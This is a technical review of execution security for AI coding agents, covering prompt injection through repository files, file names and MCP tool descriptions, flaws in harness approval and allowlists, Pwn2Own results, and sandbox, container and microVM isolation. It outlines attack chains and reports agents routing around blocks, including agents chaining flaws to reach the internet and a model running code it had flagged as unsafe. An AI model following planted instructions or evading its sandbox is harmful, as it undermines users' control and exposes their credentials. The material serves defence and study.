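# Execution security of AI coding agents: sandboxes, permissions and check-to-use races

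## How coding agents run commands, and what can go wrong

An AI coding agent is a language model connected to tools that read and edit code and run commands. A developer describes a task in ordinary language, and the agent works through it in many small steps, often without asking before each one. Commercial examples include Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, and Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. Execution security concerns which files a command can reach, which network addresses it can contact, which keys and passwords it can use, and which part of the system makes the final decision about what is allowed. Operating-system designers have worked on such questions for decades. Coding agents raise them again because an agent picks its next command after reading text that a stranger may have written.

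### The agent loop, and a running example

A language model only produces text, so a separate program, the harness, carries out actions on the machine. In each round, the harness sends the model the user's request, the history so far and a list of available tools. The model returns either a final reply or a tool call, which is a structured request such as "read this file" or "run this command". The harness checks the call against its permission rules, prompts the user for approval if the rules require it, carries out the call and adds the result to the history. This repeats until the model returns a final reply. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues, 2026) describes the same cycle in OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that can also write code. A program called the gateway collects the chat history and the permitted tools, calls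 the model, runs the tools the model selects and repeats until the task completes or fails.

Each result becomes part of what the model reads next, so a web page that the agent fetches can steer the command it issues in the following round. Each command also runs with the authority of the person who started the agent, unless something restricts it. The February 2026 version of OpenClaw that Eykholt and colleagues reviewed typically had the same privileges as the user of the host, the machine on which it ran.

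Suppose a developer clones a repository from the internet, copying the project and its history to her computer. One of the project's tests fails, so she opens a coding agent in the project directory (the workspace, which the agent is allowed to change) and asks it to fix the test. The session might go as follows.

| Tool call | Authority it uses |
|---|---|
| List the project's files | Read access to the workspace |
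| Read the test and the code under test | Read access to the workspace, or to the whole disk if the harness sets no boundary |
| Run the test suite | The right to start a process, which then runs the repository's own code |
| Install a missing package | Network access, write access to the disk and, in many package systems, permission for the package's author to run a setup script |
| Fetch documentation or a bug report | Network access, which can carry data out as well as in |
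| Edit the source file | Write access to the workspace |
| Commit the repair and push it to the shared repository | The developer's Git credentials |

Even this small request involves considerable authority. Running the tests deserves the most attention because the harness receives a short, familiar command, but the computer executes whatever code the repository's contributors wrote in the test files. Inspecting the command's text can't reveal what that code is.

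### Four sources of harm

Most researchers study hostile content in the repository or in a package it depends on. The attacker controls text and code inside the project but nothing else on the machine. The code does its harm when the test suite runs, without needing to deceive the model. The text works through prompt injection, in which the model follows words in a file, web page or tool result as if they came from its user. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Takedown*, distinguish direct injection, in which hostile words enter the user's input or the model's standing instructions, from indirect injection, in which they appear in material the model consults. A rule file, which holds a project's instructions for the agent, is a direct route because the harness inserts it into every request. A source file, bug report or web page is an indirect route, and so is even a file name if the harness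 shows the model a directory listing. The developer could lose files outside the project, the access keys in her home directory and, through those keys, control of other machines.

An attacker can also run a malicious tool server. Many agents find external tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard under which a server offers the harness a list of tools with a plain-language description of each. The harness shows those descriptions to the model, forwards the model's calls to the server and returns the results. Whoever runs the server therefore controls the descriptions, the results and the code behind the tools. All eight agents in *Takedown* supported MCP, and all eight passed tool descriptions to the model without notifying the user. The user must first choose to connect to the server, so this attack depends more on luck than planting text in a public bug report does. Once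 connected, the server receives any data the model passes to it, and its descriptions can lead the agent to use other tools on the user's files and credentials.

A coding agent can cause damage by mistake, without any attacker. The model may misread the task, delete the wrong directory, or make a test pass by changing a configuration that another project shares. These mistakes usually affect files and running services, and they are too common to ignore. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026), a survey of 39 papers, cites rates of up to 17.1% for well-meant actions that nobody had requested.

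A model can also recognise a limit and look for a way around it. If the sandbox, an enforced limit on what a process can reach, blocks the package download in the example, an agent trying to finish its task may look for another way to get the same file. No outsider controls anything here, but the model can write any tool call and try many of them. This puts both the limit and other people's machines at risk. OpenAI concluded in July 2026 that its own agents had probably attacked the model-hosting company Hugging Face during a cyber-security evaluation.

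The kernel is the core of the operating system and controls files, processes and devices. When a process asks the kernel to open a file or contact an address, nothing in the request shows whether a criminal, a confused model or a determined one caused it. A control at this level can therefore act on all four sources of harm, while a filter for hostile text addresses only the cases that involve such text.

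### The model as an untrusted component

Much of the research on prompt injection tries to make the model ignore planted instructions. Rashidi distinguishes this work, which concerns what a model decides to do, from execution security, which concerns what happens when that decision reaches the operating system. A well-behaved model can still run a destructive command if nothing blocks the command. Even an attacker who fully controls a model gains nothing from an action that the machine blocks.

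Lee and colleagues give practical reasons not to depend on the model to resist hostile instructions. Developers can train a model to tell instructions from data, but this training does not help when the hostile text is in a rule file or a tool description, because the harness presents those as instructions. Filters that search for known patterns miss new wordings. Deceptive text can also mislead a language model used as a judge.

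*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) argues that a model processes untrusted content and composes actions at the same time, so data and commands can't be cleanly separated as they would be in ordinary software. Training makes the model less likely to follow a planted instruction, but the model remains "at best, probabilistic", which is a weak basis for a guarantee when the attacker can try again. In one of the products that Eykholt and colleagues tested, the assistant gave detailed feedback even on failed injections, so an attacker could refine the wording in a private project before using it on a valuable one. A property that must always hold, such as "no process that the agent starts can read the developer's keys", therefore has to rest on something whose behaviour does not depend on the text the model reads. The paper names isolation, which restricts what a process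 can reach, and mediation, which puts a check between the model's request and its effect. It treats better training like the hardening of any single component, as worthwhile but rarely enough.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) makes the point by analogy with the operating system, which treats every process as untrusted. A kernel denies a program access to another user's files whether or not the program is malicious. These two papers should not count as independent support for each other, since Rashidi found the same fourteen authors on both and treated them as a single work. Other designs start from the same premise. *Bounded Agents* (2026) lists the parts that an attacker can influence: the model's outputs, retrieved pages, the user's documents, tool results, messages from other agents and natural-language instructions from any source. The design treats all of these as data and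 accepts authorisation only from signed records that the surrounding infrastructure holds. *AgentKernel* (2026) places the whole agent outside the trusted computing base, the set of components that must work correctly for the security guarantee to hold.

In *Bounded Agents*, that set includes the service that establishes identity, the one that decides on policy, the gateway that enforces the decision, the approval service and the audit log. The design assumes that the attacker cannot compromise any of them. This moves trust from the model to ordinary software, which engineers know how to inspect and repair, but it helps only if the software is well built. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* also concedes that deciding where to put the checks is harder around a model than around a conventional program.

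Isolation does not prevent harm that an agent can do with the permissions the user has granted. The agent in the example must be able to edit the source file, so the sandbox allows a repair that makes the test pass but also weakens a password check. The damage comes later, when the developer accepts the change and other people run it. Eykholt and colleagues list such patches among an attacker's aims, including some that introduce a flaw immediately and others that stay dormant until a downstream project uses the code. They describe an agent as a "controllable insider". In the company they studied, the monitoring systems did not flag malicious activity because it came from a trusted internal service rather than an outside address.

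This objection is right, and it means that execution security can guarantee less. Limits on execution restrict how much damage a hijacked or mistaken model can do, but they don't prevent damage within those limits. For that, the developer still depends on permissions that fit the task, on tests, and on a person who reads the change before accepting it. How much access the agent is given therefore matters as much as how well the limits are enforced, and the products that researchers have tested so far tended to give agents a great deal of access.

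### What tests of real products found

In 2025, Lee and colleagues examined eight widely used coding agents, four of them extensions to Microsoft's VS Code editor and four with their own editor. They did not name the agents because they were still disclosing the flaws to the vendors. They placed a proxy between each agent and its model to record the messages, and sent prompts that would trigger each tool. They then studied the program itself, reading the source code where the vendor published it and reverse engineering the program where not. Two of the agents kept part of their logic on the vendor's servers, where the researchers could not see it. The flaws fell into a few classes, all familiar from older software.

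| Flaw class | What Lee and colleagues found | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Missing validation of tool calls | Two agents carried out calls to tools that the user had disabled | The harness compares every call with the list of tools now in force |
| File access beyond the workspace | Three agents read outside files without approval, and one of the three also wrote them; six of the seven agents with file tools mishandled symbolic links, which are entries that point to another location | Resolve each path to its real location, then decide |
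| Settings within the agent's reach | One agent kept its approval switch in the workspace; another kept there, open to editing, the commands that start MCP servers | Store settings where the agent cannot write |
| Approval by the model | One agent, by default, let the model state whether a command needed approval | Make the decision outside the model |
| Incomplete command parsing | Four agents checked only some of the special characters that join or nest shell commands, and two checked none | Ask the user whenever such characters appear, as the remaining two agents did |
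| Loose allowlist matching | One agent searched for a permitted command anywhere in the line | Match the program that will actually run |
| Unguarded exits for data | One agent fetched web pages without asking; another's diagram viewer loaded images from outside addresses | Control every outgoing request, including those from viewers |

Tool calls could go unvalidated partly because no standard specified whether the model provider or the harness should check them. The OpenAI, Gemini and Grok APIs rejected calls to tools that the harness had not offered, but Anthropic's did not. A harness that assumed the provider did the check could end up with no check at all.

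Combinations of flaws mattered more than single flaws. In their default settings, five of the eight agents let the researchers run arbitrary commands on the user's machine without a request for approval, and four of those five also let them extract files from anywhere on it, again without a request. One chain of flaws is close to the running example. A harmless repository includes a third-party module, and the name of a file in that module contains an instruction. The developer only has to ask for help with her code to trigger the attack, because the harness puts a complete file listing into its first message to the model, whatever the task. The harness also relies on the model's output to determine whether approval is needed, and the planted instruction tells the model to state that it isn't.

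Security engineers call a component a reference monitor if every protected action must pass through it and the agent cannot alter it. An approval switch in a file that the agent can edit does not meet this definition, and neither does an approval field that the model fills in. These failures don't show that system-level enforcement is a poor idea, because in both cases the enforcement depended on something the model controlled.

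The phrase "without user interaction" can mislead, because the user still opens a project or asks the agent to read a page. Some vendors declined reports for that reason and called the behaviour intended. This defence is weak, because the products are meant for tasks like reading bug reports and cloning repositories. The study's main weakness is that readers cannot check its findings against current versions of the agents, which it does not name. Of the 15 issues on its final list, two had received fixes and entries in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities (CVE).

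The catalogue entry CVE-2025-53773 records a command-injection flaw in GitHub Copilot and Microsoft's Visual Studio 2022. In this kind of flaw, text that a program should handle as data becomes part of a command. Rashidi, who checked the entry in the US National Vulnerability Database, reports a severity score of 7.8 out of 10 and a fix in version 17.14.12. He also lists two entries for Claude Code, both about what happens before a user has confirmed that they trust a project.

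Eykholt and colleagues at IBM Research tested two proprietary agent systems in 2025 and gained code execution on the hosting platform in both.

The first was an assistant that diagnoses bugs reported on GitHub. When a repository's owner tags a bug report, one set of models locates the fault, another may write a patch, and the owner reviews the result. The testers had access to the source code and a non-production copy of the system, though they judged that a determined outsider could have worked out the same information. The weakest attacker they considered could only view the code and file a bug report, but that was enough to corrupt the proposed fix and to run commands on the vendor's servers. The fix could be corrupted because the assistant often relied on the report when it contradicted the code. The developers had restricted the assistant to an allowlist of shell commands, drawn from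 those it had used in benchmark tests, and had banned certain options. But some of the allowed utilities can start other programs, and the filter compared strings without accounting for that. The remedy is to leave such utilities off the list, or to confine them so tightly that the programs they start can do no harm.

Neither the container nor human approval helped. A container is a group of processes that has its own view of files and the network but still uses the host's kernel. This one could contact outside servers and read cloud storage that held copies of other customers' repositories. The development team held that an owner who tags a report has consented to everything the assistant then does. But the assistant reads the raw text, which can contain passages that don't appear on the formatted page the owner sees.

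The second product let customers build their own agents, with a Python interpreter and a way to write custom tools. Users were allowed to run code from the start, so the risk depended on what that code could reach. Outbound network traffic was unrestricted, system calls (requests from a program to the kernel) were only minimally filtered, and the container held certificates and the addresses of internal services. Files also persisted between sessions, which risked exposing one customer's data to another. When the testers asked for code that would open a remote connection, the model identified the code as potentially unsafe, then wrote and ran it anyway. A debugging page also let users run custom tools without involving the model, which bypassed any protection the model might have provided.

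A single team tested two products, which is not enough to show how common such flaws are, and the second product was a playground whose designers expected customers to add safeguards later. The tests do cast doubt on the belief that internal review had already dealt with the problem. According to Eykholt and colleagues, the first product's developers had relied on cloud infrastructure that had worked well for applications with fixed functions.

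The Zero Day Initiative, a Trend Micro programme that pays researchers for undisclosed flaws, runs Pwn2Own, a public contest that tests the security of named products. In Berlin in May 2026, the contest included coding agents as a category for the first time. Under the rules in *Announcing Pwn2Own Berlin for 2026* (Childs, 2026), an entry had to exploit a flaw in the agent through something the contestant controlled, such as a web page, a repository or a media file, and the route had to be a common use of a coding agent. The rules excluded manipulation of the model that crosses no security boundary, flaws that require an unsafe or permission-free mode, and deceptive displays unrelated to permission prompts. The contest therefore tested execution security almost exactly as this field defines it, in the configuration that a careful user would have.

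*Pwn2Own Berlin 2026* (Childs, 2026) reports that the Swiss firm Compass Security won $40,000 on the opening day for exploiting Codex through a single flaw in how it handled control sequences in input. It also reports two wins against Cursor and another against Codex the next day, and a last win against Codex on May 16. The contest uses the term "collision" for an exploit that works on stage but uses a flaw that the vendor or the organisers already knew about.

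| Target | Attempts | Wins | Collisions | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 5 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Cursor | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Code | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |

The results list Claude Desktop as the target of one of the four Claude entries, although Trend Micro's *GenAI Is Both Hunter and Hunted at Pwn2Own Berlin 2026* (2026) counts four teams against Claude Code. Ten of the eleven attempts succeeded, but that rate does not apply to attackers in general, because contestants prepare in advance and the organisers chose among a record number of submissions. The lack of wins against Claude Code is not evidence of strong security, because every attempt on it succeeded on stage and a random draw decides which of two teams with the same flaw goes first.

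Trend Micro traces the weaknesses in all three products to similar causes, though it was still withholding technical details when it published its account. The agents call developer tools that have gathered powerful features over the years, and they ask users to accept risks that the users may be unable to judge. The first cause matches what Eykholt and colleagues found in permitted shell utilities, and the second matches what they found in human approval. The category returned, with the same exclusions, at Pwn2Own Ireland in October 2026. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Pwn2Own Hackers Find 32 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities on Day One* (2026), the Ikotas Labs team beat Codex again on the opening day, as it had in Berlin, this time with a single argument-injection flaw. In this class of flaw, an attacker's text is passed as an option to a program that the agent is allowed to run.

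## Isolating the process: system sandboxes, containers and virtual machines

Suppose one of the tests in the running example contains a hostile line that opens the developer's private SSH key, the file that lets her log in to other computers. To open the file, the test must make a system call, which is a request to a kernel. Isolation designs differ in which kernel handles the call and in how much of the host's code a hostile program can reach through such calls. According to *Let's discuss sandbox isolation* (Shayon, 2026), Linux offers roughly 340 system calls, each an entry point to a kernel with tens of millions of lines of C.

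### Opening one file under four designs

In an operating-system sandbox, the host's kernel enforces extra rules on a process. On macOS, harnesses use Seatbelt, a built-in feature that makes the kernel check a process's requests against a policy. On Linux, they combine several tools. Bubblewrap starts a command in its own namespaces, which are private versions of things that processes normally share, such as the table of mounted file systems. Landlock lets a process give up access to chosen parts of the disk. Seccomp blocks certain kinds of system call by comparing each call's number and raw arguments with a list. It cannot read a file's path, so it can't block access to one file while allowing access to another.

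When the test tries to open the key, seccomp allows the call, because almost every program opens files. The host's kernel then looks up the path in the private mount table and applies the vendor's file rules, which determine the result. *Codex CLI Sandbox Internals* (Vaughan, 2026) describes a Linux version of Codex in which bubblewrap mounts the entire disk read-only, makes the workspace writable, and then makes the project's Git directory read-only again. Under those rules alone, the test can read the key but not overwrite it. To do more, an attacker needs a gap in the rules or a bug in how the kernel handles a call that seccomp allows.

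A container relies on the same Linux features but starts from an image, a packaged file system with its own programs and libraries. The developer's home directory isn't in the image, so the path to her key doesn't exist inside the container unless someone has mounted that directory. The host's kernel still handles the container's system calls. Docker's default seccomp profile blocks 40 to 50 of them, and the others run the same kernel code that the host's own programs use. A flaw in any of that code can therefore expose the host even if the namespaces work correctly.

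The program that sets up the container can also have flaws. One in runc, the standard container runtime, was disclosed in January 2024 as CVE-2024-21626. Runc failed to close a file descriptor, a handle to something already open, before it handed control to the container. Code inside could use the handle to reach the host's files, even though the container's private view of the disk was intact. To prevent this, the runtime must close every such handle before the handover, and operators must install the corrected release. Three more runc flaws followed in 2025, all involving races while the runtime set up mounts.

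gVisor puts a user-space kernel, the Sentry, between the test and the host. The host's kernel intercepts the test's call and hands it to the Sentry, which carries it out in its own code, written in the memory-safe language Go. The Sentry doesn't open files on the host's disk itself. It sends a request over a restricted protocol to a separate process, the Gofer. As in a container, the key is absent unless someone has mounted the home directory. To escape, an attacker must take over the Sentry and then find another flaw that is reachable through the few calls the Sentry may make to the host. Shayon puts their number at about 70, while Andronchik and Lokhmakov (2026), in *AI Code Sandboxes*, counted 84 in the filter of the version they tested.

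In a microVM, the call goes to a guest kernel, a complete Linux kernel that serves only that virtual machine. The guest kernel looks for the key on a virtual disk that doesn't contain it. It sends a request outside the virtual machine only when it needs a disk block, a network packet or another device service. The virtual machine monitor, an ordinary program on the host, handles the request by simulating the device. Firecracker, the monitor behind Amazon's Lambda service, simulates very few devices to keep the attack surface small.

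An attacker who takes over the guest kernel controls only the guest, because the processor keeps the guest's memory separate from the host's. To reach the host, the attacker needs another flaw, either in the monitor or in the hypervisor (the part of the host's system that operates the processor's virtualisation features).

The designs also differ in what they demand of the developer's machine and tools.

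| Design | Start-up and memory | Compatibility |
|---|---|---|
| Operating-system sandbox | Starts an ordinary process, with no second kernel or disk image | Works with the developer's installed tools, within the file and network rules |
| Container | Starts ordinary processes, but needs an image on disk | Needs the project's tools in the image; running containers inside it usually takes extra privileges |
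| gVisor | Boots no guest system, but adds work to every system call, most noticeably in file-heavy tasks | Implements about 200 Linux calls; programs that depend on some newer ones fail |
| MicroVM | Boots its own kernel, in milliseconds by Shayon's account, and needs memory for it | Runs ordinary Linux software, including Docker, but cannot run native macOS applications |

Start-up time matters little if one sandbox lasts for a whole session, and much more if the harness creates a new one for every command. Some platforms shorten start-up by booting a virtual machine once, installing the dependencies, saving its state and starting new sandboxes from copies of that state.

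Compatibility may matter more to a developer, because many projects need Docker for their own tests. Docker's *Why MicroVMs* (2026) points out that an agent running containers inside a container needs elevated privileges, which weaken the outer container's isolation. According to Shayon, turning on Docker's privileged mode to gain a single permission also removes the system-call filter, the other restrictions on privilege and the isolation of devices. A microVM avoids this problem by giving the agent its own copy of Docker inside the virtual machine.

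WebAssembly, a format for code that runs inside a memory-safe runtime, goes further and offers no system calls. The program can call only the functions that the host supplies. This suits code written for the format, but not a coding agent, which has to install system packages and run arbitrary shell commands.

### What the products isolate by default

The four best-known command-line and desktop agents all rely on operating-system sandboxes or offer them as an option. They differ in whether the sandbox is on by default and in how much of the agent it encloses.

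| Product | Default | What the sandbox allows |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Off | Once enabled, shell commands run within limits on files and network |
| Codex | On, in "workspace-write" mode | Writing in the workspace, with the network off |
| Cursor | On | Reading most of the disk and writing in the workspace and the temporary directory; network requests and other writes need approval |
| Gemini CLI | Off | Depends on the sandbox the user enables |

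The Codex entry is based on OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, and the other defaults are based on Shayon's February 2026 survey. Vendors change these designs quickly. In November 2025, Willison's *OpenAI Codex CLI Sandbox Implementation Analysis* listed Landlock and seccomp as Codex's mechanisms on Linux, but by May 2026 Vaughan was describing bubblewrap as the main one.

According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code's built-in sandbox restricts the Bash tool, which runs shell commands, and every process those commands start. The tools that read, edit and write files run inside Claude Code itself and follow its permission rules instead. A sandbox rule that denies shell commands access to a directory doesn't stop the Read tool, and Anthropic notes that the sandbox's list of allowed domains doesn't limit the tool that fetches web pages.

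A suitable sandbox rule stops the hostile test from opening the SSH key, but a planted instruction could lead the model to request the same file through the Read tool. The developer also needs a permission rule because the two routes reach the same files under separate controls, as a University of Vermont guide explains.

There is a reasonable case for treating file tools and shell commands differently. A file tool runs the vendor's code and receives a structured request containing a path that the harness can check, while a shell command may run code that nobody has checked. But this depends on the harness checking paths correctly, which most of the agents that Lee and colleagues tested failed to do.

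Running programs outside the sandbox is harder to justify when other people wrote them. Local MCP servers run there with the user's full access, and so do command hooks, which Claude Code runs automatically at set points in a session. Even a strict Bash sandbox therefore doesn't protect a developer who installs a malicious server. Anthropic's remedy is to run the whole Claude Code process in a container, a virtual machine or its open-source sandbox runtime, so that one boundary covers everything.

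Under the "on-request" policy, Codex works inside its sandbox and, according to OpenAI, asks for approval when it needs to go outside it. Codex also requires approval for any call to an MCP tool that the server labels as destructive. This is useful when a correctly labeled tool could delete something, but it gives much less assurance against a malicious server, which can omit the label.

According to Shayon, Cursor's sandbox reduced interruptions by roughly 40% compared with asking for approval of every command. This figure measures convenience, but it also matters for security because a developer who sees fewer prompts has more attention for each one.

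### Putting the whole agent in a virtual machine

*SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026) describes a microVM sandbox for macOS that contains both the agent and the commands it runs. Before building it, Prasakis surveyed 80 people, mostly engineers, from his professional network, a Zurich start-up community and Georgia Tech. Of the 68 who used coding agents, 26 currently ran them in an isolation environment, seven had stopped doing so and 35 never had. Of those 35, 21 had never considered it.

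The survey is informal and biased in both directions. A third of the agent users worked in security, so sandboxing is probably rarer among developers in general. But seven of the people who had "never" used an isolation environment explained that their agent's built-in sandbox was sufficient. The 38% figure therefore covers people who knowingly chose an isolation environment and leaves out some whose agent may have supplied one.

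Of the 33 current and former users who reported what had made sandboxes difficult, eight named network connections and ports, eight named having to set up their tools and logins again, and seven named sharing files with the host. Only four said the sandbox was slow. SideKernel's design follows from these answers.

Running one command in a project directory starts a temporary virtual machine with that directory mounted inside it. The virtual machine monitor is written in Swift on top of Apple's virtualisation framework. It boots a reduced Linux kernel and an Ubuntu file system, and checks both against fixed cryptographic hashes to detect altered copies. A small program inside the guest mounts the shared directory and forwards any port that a development server opens. A proxy on the host adds the Claude credentials to outgoing requests, so the credentials stay out of the guest except briefly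 during a first login. The agent can request a file from elsewhere on the Mac, and the user approves the transfer in a window outside the virtual machine.

Prasakis acknowledges that some of this convenience weakens the isolation. The agent can read, change or destroy anything in the mounted directory. Automatic port forwarding lets a malicious agent offer a service to the host without anyone's approval. The network is open unless the user turns on a switch that blocks everything except Anthropic's interface. SideKernel users can't permit other addresses, so they can't let the agent download packages while blocking the rest of the network.

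Prasakis evaluated the design with 23 tests of whether a sandbox has a built-in way to perform a given task, such as copying an image into the agent's session or keeping installed packages after a restart. He fixed the pass criteria before each round and ran the tests on five products.

| Product | File sharing (9 tests) | Network and ports (5) | Set-up and persistence (9) | Total (23) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
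| SideKernel | 8 | 3 | 8 | 19 |
| Docker Sandboxes | 6 | 5 | 8 | 19 |
| microsandbox | 5 | 3 | 4 | 12 |
| Shuru | 5 | 3 | 4 | 12 |
| SmolVM | 5 | 3 | 4 | 12 |

These numbers cover only features. SideKernel's developer chose, ran and scored the tests himself, and every test counts equally, whether it concerns the clipboard or the network. He did not measure start-up time, memory use or resistance to escape, and nobody has done a formal security review of the code. The study's evidence about why people avoid sandboxes is more useful, because their complaints concern everyday work far more than speed.

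Docker Sandboxes, which matched SideKernel's total, encloses the whole agent in the same way. Docker wrote a new virtual machine monitor for it because Firecracker runs only on Linux hosts, and many developers use macOS or Windows. The company says users face "no tradeoff" between isolation and speed, but supports this only by saying that cold starts are fast.

Docker's *Architecture* explains that installed packages and files remain in the virtual machine after the agent stops, until the user deletes the sandbox, although Docker's announcement calls these machines "disposable". This spares the developer repeated set-up, but anything a hostile package leaves behind also remains.

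### Five products on one host

Andronchik and Lokhmakov provide the most detailed comparison of such boundaries. They installed five products on a single Linux server in their default configurations. Each product wraps an engine, the component that does the isolating. Three of the engines create microVMs, one is gVisor and one is runc. The authors assessed each product or its engine on six axes:

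- how much of the host's kernel it exposes;
- what information about the host it leaks;
- whether an operator can add further Linux protections;
- its public record of vulnerabilities;
- how quickly repairs reach the product;
- whether its developers fuzz it, that is, feed it large numbers of generated inputs to find bugs.

They deliberately gave no overall score, on the grounds that operators weigh these concerns differently.

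| Product and engine | Distinct host calls, light workload | Attack primitives reachable, of 14 | Host details leaked, of 28 probes | Engine CVEs in two years (escapes) | Days on one engine version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| arrakis (Cloud Hypervisor, microVM) | 5 | 12 | 1 | 2 (1) | 471 |
| e2b (Firecracker, microVM) | 13 | 7 | 0 | 2 (2) | 399, if self-hosted |
| microsandbox (libkrun, microVM) | 22 | 11 | 0 | 0 (0) | Regular updates |
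| gVisor (runsc, user-space kernel) | 33 | 5 | 2 | 3 (0) | Continuous updates |
| daytona (runc, container) | 57 | 11 | 10 | 4 (4) | Regular updates |

To count host calls, the researchers ran a trivial command a hundred times in each sandbox and traced which kinds of system call its engine made to the host. In a microVM, the guest kernel handles the command's calls, so the trace shows only the monitor's calls. Cloud Hypervisor made five kinds of call, or eight under a heavier workload that loaded Python data libraries. The lists for gVisor and runc are longer partly because their traces also include the programs' own activity.

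The primitive count comes from a program inside the sandbox that attempted 14 operations, each associated with a family of past kernel attacks or container escapes, and recorded whether a kernel accepted each request. In arrakis, 12 succeeded, including opening the device through which Linux programs create virtual machines. The researchers sent this device three harmless queries and received genuine answers, but did not create a virtual machine.

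This is how arrakis can be best on one measure and worst on the other. A trivial command never touches the virtualisation device, so the trace does not show that hostile code could. Disabling nested virtualisation, the ability to run one virtual machine inside another, would remove that exposure and reduce the count to 11, level with microsandbox and daytona but still well behind e2b.

A primitive is reachable if a request gets to the relevant kernel code, but an attack also needs an unpatched bug in that code. In daytona, the requests reached the host's own kernel, so a successful attack would give control of the host. In a microVM, most of these requests go to the guest kernel, and an attacker who compromises it still has to get past the monitor.

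Microsandbox and daytona therefore both score 11, although what an attacker would gain differs greatly between them. The configuration of e2b's guest system also seems a likelier cause of its good result than the one Andronchik and Lokhmakov give, which is Firecracker's strict filter permitting only 55 system calls. That filter restricts the calls Firecracker makes to the host, not the calls a program in the guest makes to the guest kernel.

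A small attack surface also doesn't guarantee that the code behind it is sound. Both of Firecracker's recent CVEs are classed as escape vulnerabilities, although nobody has published a complete attack for the more severe one. The flaws were in Firecracker's own code, and its filter does not correct such flaws. Microsandbox's record looks better because its engine, libkrun, has no published CVEs, but libkrun also has no public fuzzing and no published academic study. The paper does not rank Microsandbox on this axis because an absence of reports may only mean that few people have looked.

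gVisor is the only one of the five engines with continuous public fuzzing, although the authors do not rank its isolation class as the strongest. Cloud Hypervisor has 18 fuzzing programs, but its automated checks only confirm that they compile. In May 2026 its maintainers fixed a memory flaw in the simulated disk that could let a guest take over the host. An outside auditor working by hand had reported the flaw, even though one of the 18 programs covers that component.

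The same flaw shows why patch lag matters. Cloud Hypervisor's maintainers released a fix the day they disclosed the flaw, but Arrakis was still on a version from February 2025, 12 releases behind, so its users remained exposed to a publicly known flaw. e2b's default configuration for self-hosting had not changed since April 2025 and lacked a Firecracker fix that had been available for at least 44 days. Outsiders can't tell which version e2b's own cloud service runs.

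Daytona, which has the weakest isolation of the five, received runc's fixes through Docker's regular packages. gVisor's developers often ship a fix months before they publish the CVE, so users who keep up with its releases get it early. An operator who chooses a microVM for its strong boundary therefore has to check who updates the engine and how often. These dates are as of May 2026, and a single new release could change them.

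The information leaks are less serious by themselves, but they help an attacker plan. Daytona revealed ten details of the host, including its disk serial numbers, which would let hostile code recognise the same machine later. Arrakis revealed the processor model, and gVisor revealed the machine's total memory and product name.

Daytona also did worst on added protections, because it starts every container in privileged mode. An operator could not add five of the seven Linux protections the researchers considered without changing Daytona's source code. An ordinary Docker container keeps its default filter, so Daytona's results make containers look weaker than they usually are.

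Andronchik and Lokhmakov tested the case of a single operator running untrusted code on their own machine. They did not examine attacks between customers sharing a server or attempt any escapes. gVisor is the only product they pass without reservations on resistance to escape, but they have reservations about its leaks and about one protection that operators cannot add. No product passes on every count. The study gives no start-up times or memory figures, and we can infer little from its tests on a Linux server about how the same engines would behave on a developer's Mac.

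### How strong a boundary a laptop needs

Security engineers often say that a container is not a security boundary. Shayon says the same of namespaces, which he calls "visibility walls", and the public record supports him. All four of runc's CVEs in the two-year period were escapes of some kind. In the same period the Linux kernel had about 3,500 CVEs, against 11 for the five engines together. Only the kernel CVEs that an unprivileged program can trigger matter to a container, but that still leaves a much larger attack surface than a microVM exposes.

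Shayon nevertheless defends lightweight sandboxes on a developer's machine, where no other customers share the kernel. He worries about an agent that is "mostly helpful but occasionally careless or confused" and that reads a credential or writes outside the project. An operating-system sandbox stops those mistakes with almost no overhead if its rules cover the files involved.

That defence is convincing for a developer working on her own code, but less so in the running example, where the test suite contains code from a stranger who may know a kernel flaw. It also assumes that the agent will not try to escape. Prasakis cites the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's agents found and chained several vulnerabilities to reach the internet. The benchmark SandboxEscapeBench now measures how well agents break out of containers with planted flaws.

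But many of the flaws that Lee and colleagues found were in the harness, and a stronger kernel boundary around shell commands alone would not have closed them. On a laptop, it makes sense to consider what the boundary covers before how strong it is. An unprivileged container that holds the entire agent and mounts only the workspace prevents the test suite, the Read tool and any MCP server started inside it from reading the SSH key. A sandbox that covers only shell commands and leaves the disk readable lets all of them read the key, even though both designs depend on the host's kernel.

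On a Mac, the comparison favours containers a little more because Docker runs them all inside one shared Linux virtual machine. An attacker who escapes from a container lands in that virtual machine and still has to reach macOS. Prasakis regards whether microVMs are better than Seatbelt as an open question that depends on the threat.

"No security boundary" is too strong a description of a well-configured container, but it is a fair warning for anyone running hostile code in one. For familiar projects, an operating-system sandbox that is on from the start is a reasonable default, since most people in Prasakis's survey who had never used an isolation environment had not thought about it. A stranger's repository, or an agent that will work unattended for hours, justifies running the whole agent in a microVM with an up-to-date engine. Even then, hostile code can alter any folder the developer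 shares with the virtual machine and, if the network is open, send out anything the machine contains.

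## Files the agent can change and the host trusts

Suppose a developer runs the whole agent in a microVM that mounts only her project, and keeps the same folder open in the editor on her laptop to watch the agent's changes. Hostile code in the test suite can't leave the virtual machine, but it can change any file in the project, including the copy of the Python interpreter that many projects keep there. If it replaces that interpreter with its own program, an editor extension that looks for the project's interpreter and runs it will start the planted program on the laptop with the developer's full permissions. The attack doesn't require a flaw in the guest kernel or the virtual machine monitor.

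Here, a program trusts a file if it acts on the contents without checking who wrote them. Editors, version-control tools and build systems treat project files this way because, until recently, people wrote those files and colleagues reviewed them. *The Week of Sandbox Escapes*, a report from Pillar Security (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, 2026), distinguishes what an agent's process can run, which files it can change, and what programs outside the sandbox later do with those files. A sandbox around the agent limits what it can run and change, but has no effect on an editor that the developer started herself.

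The weakness is older than coding agents. In 2022 Microsoft described an earlier flaw in Word, which runs in a sandbox on macOS. Word could write a file into the folder from which the operating system starts programs when a user signs in. A system process starts those programs, so they don't inherit Word's restrictions. Microsoft fixed the flaw by blocking writes to that folder and others like it. A word processor doesn't need to write to those folders, but a coding agent often has to change build scripts, tests and project settings to do its job.

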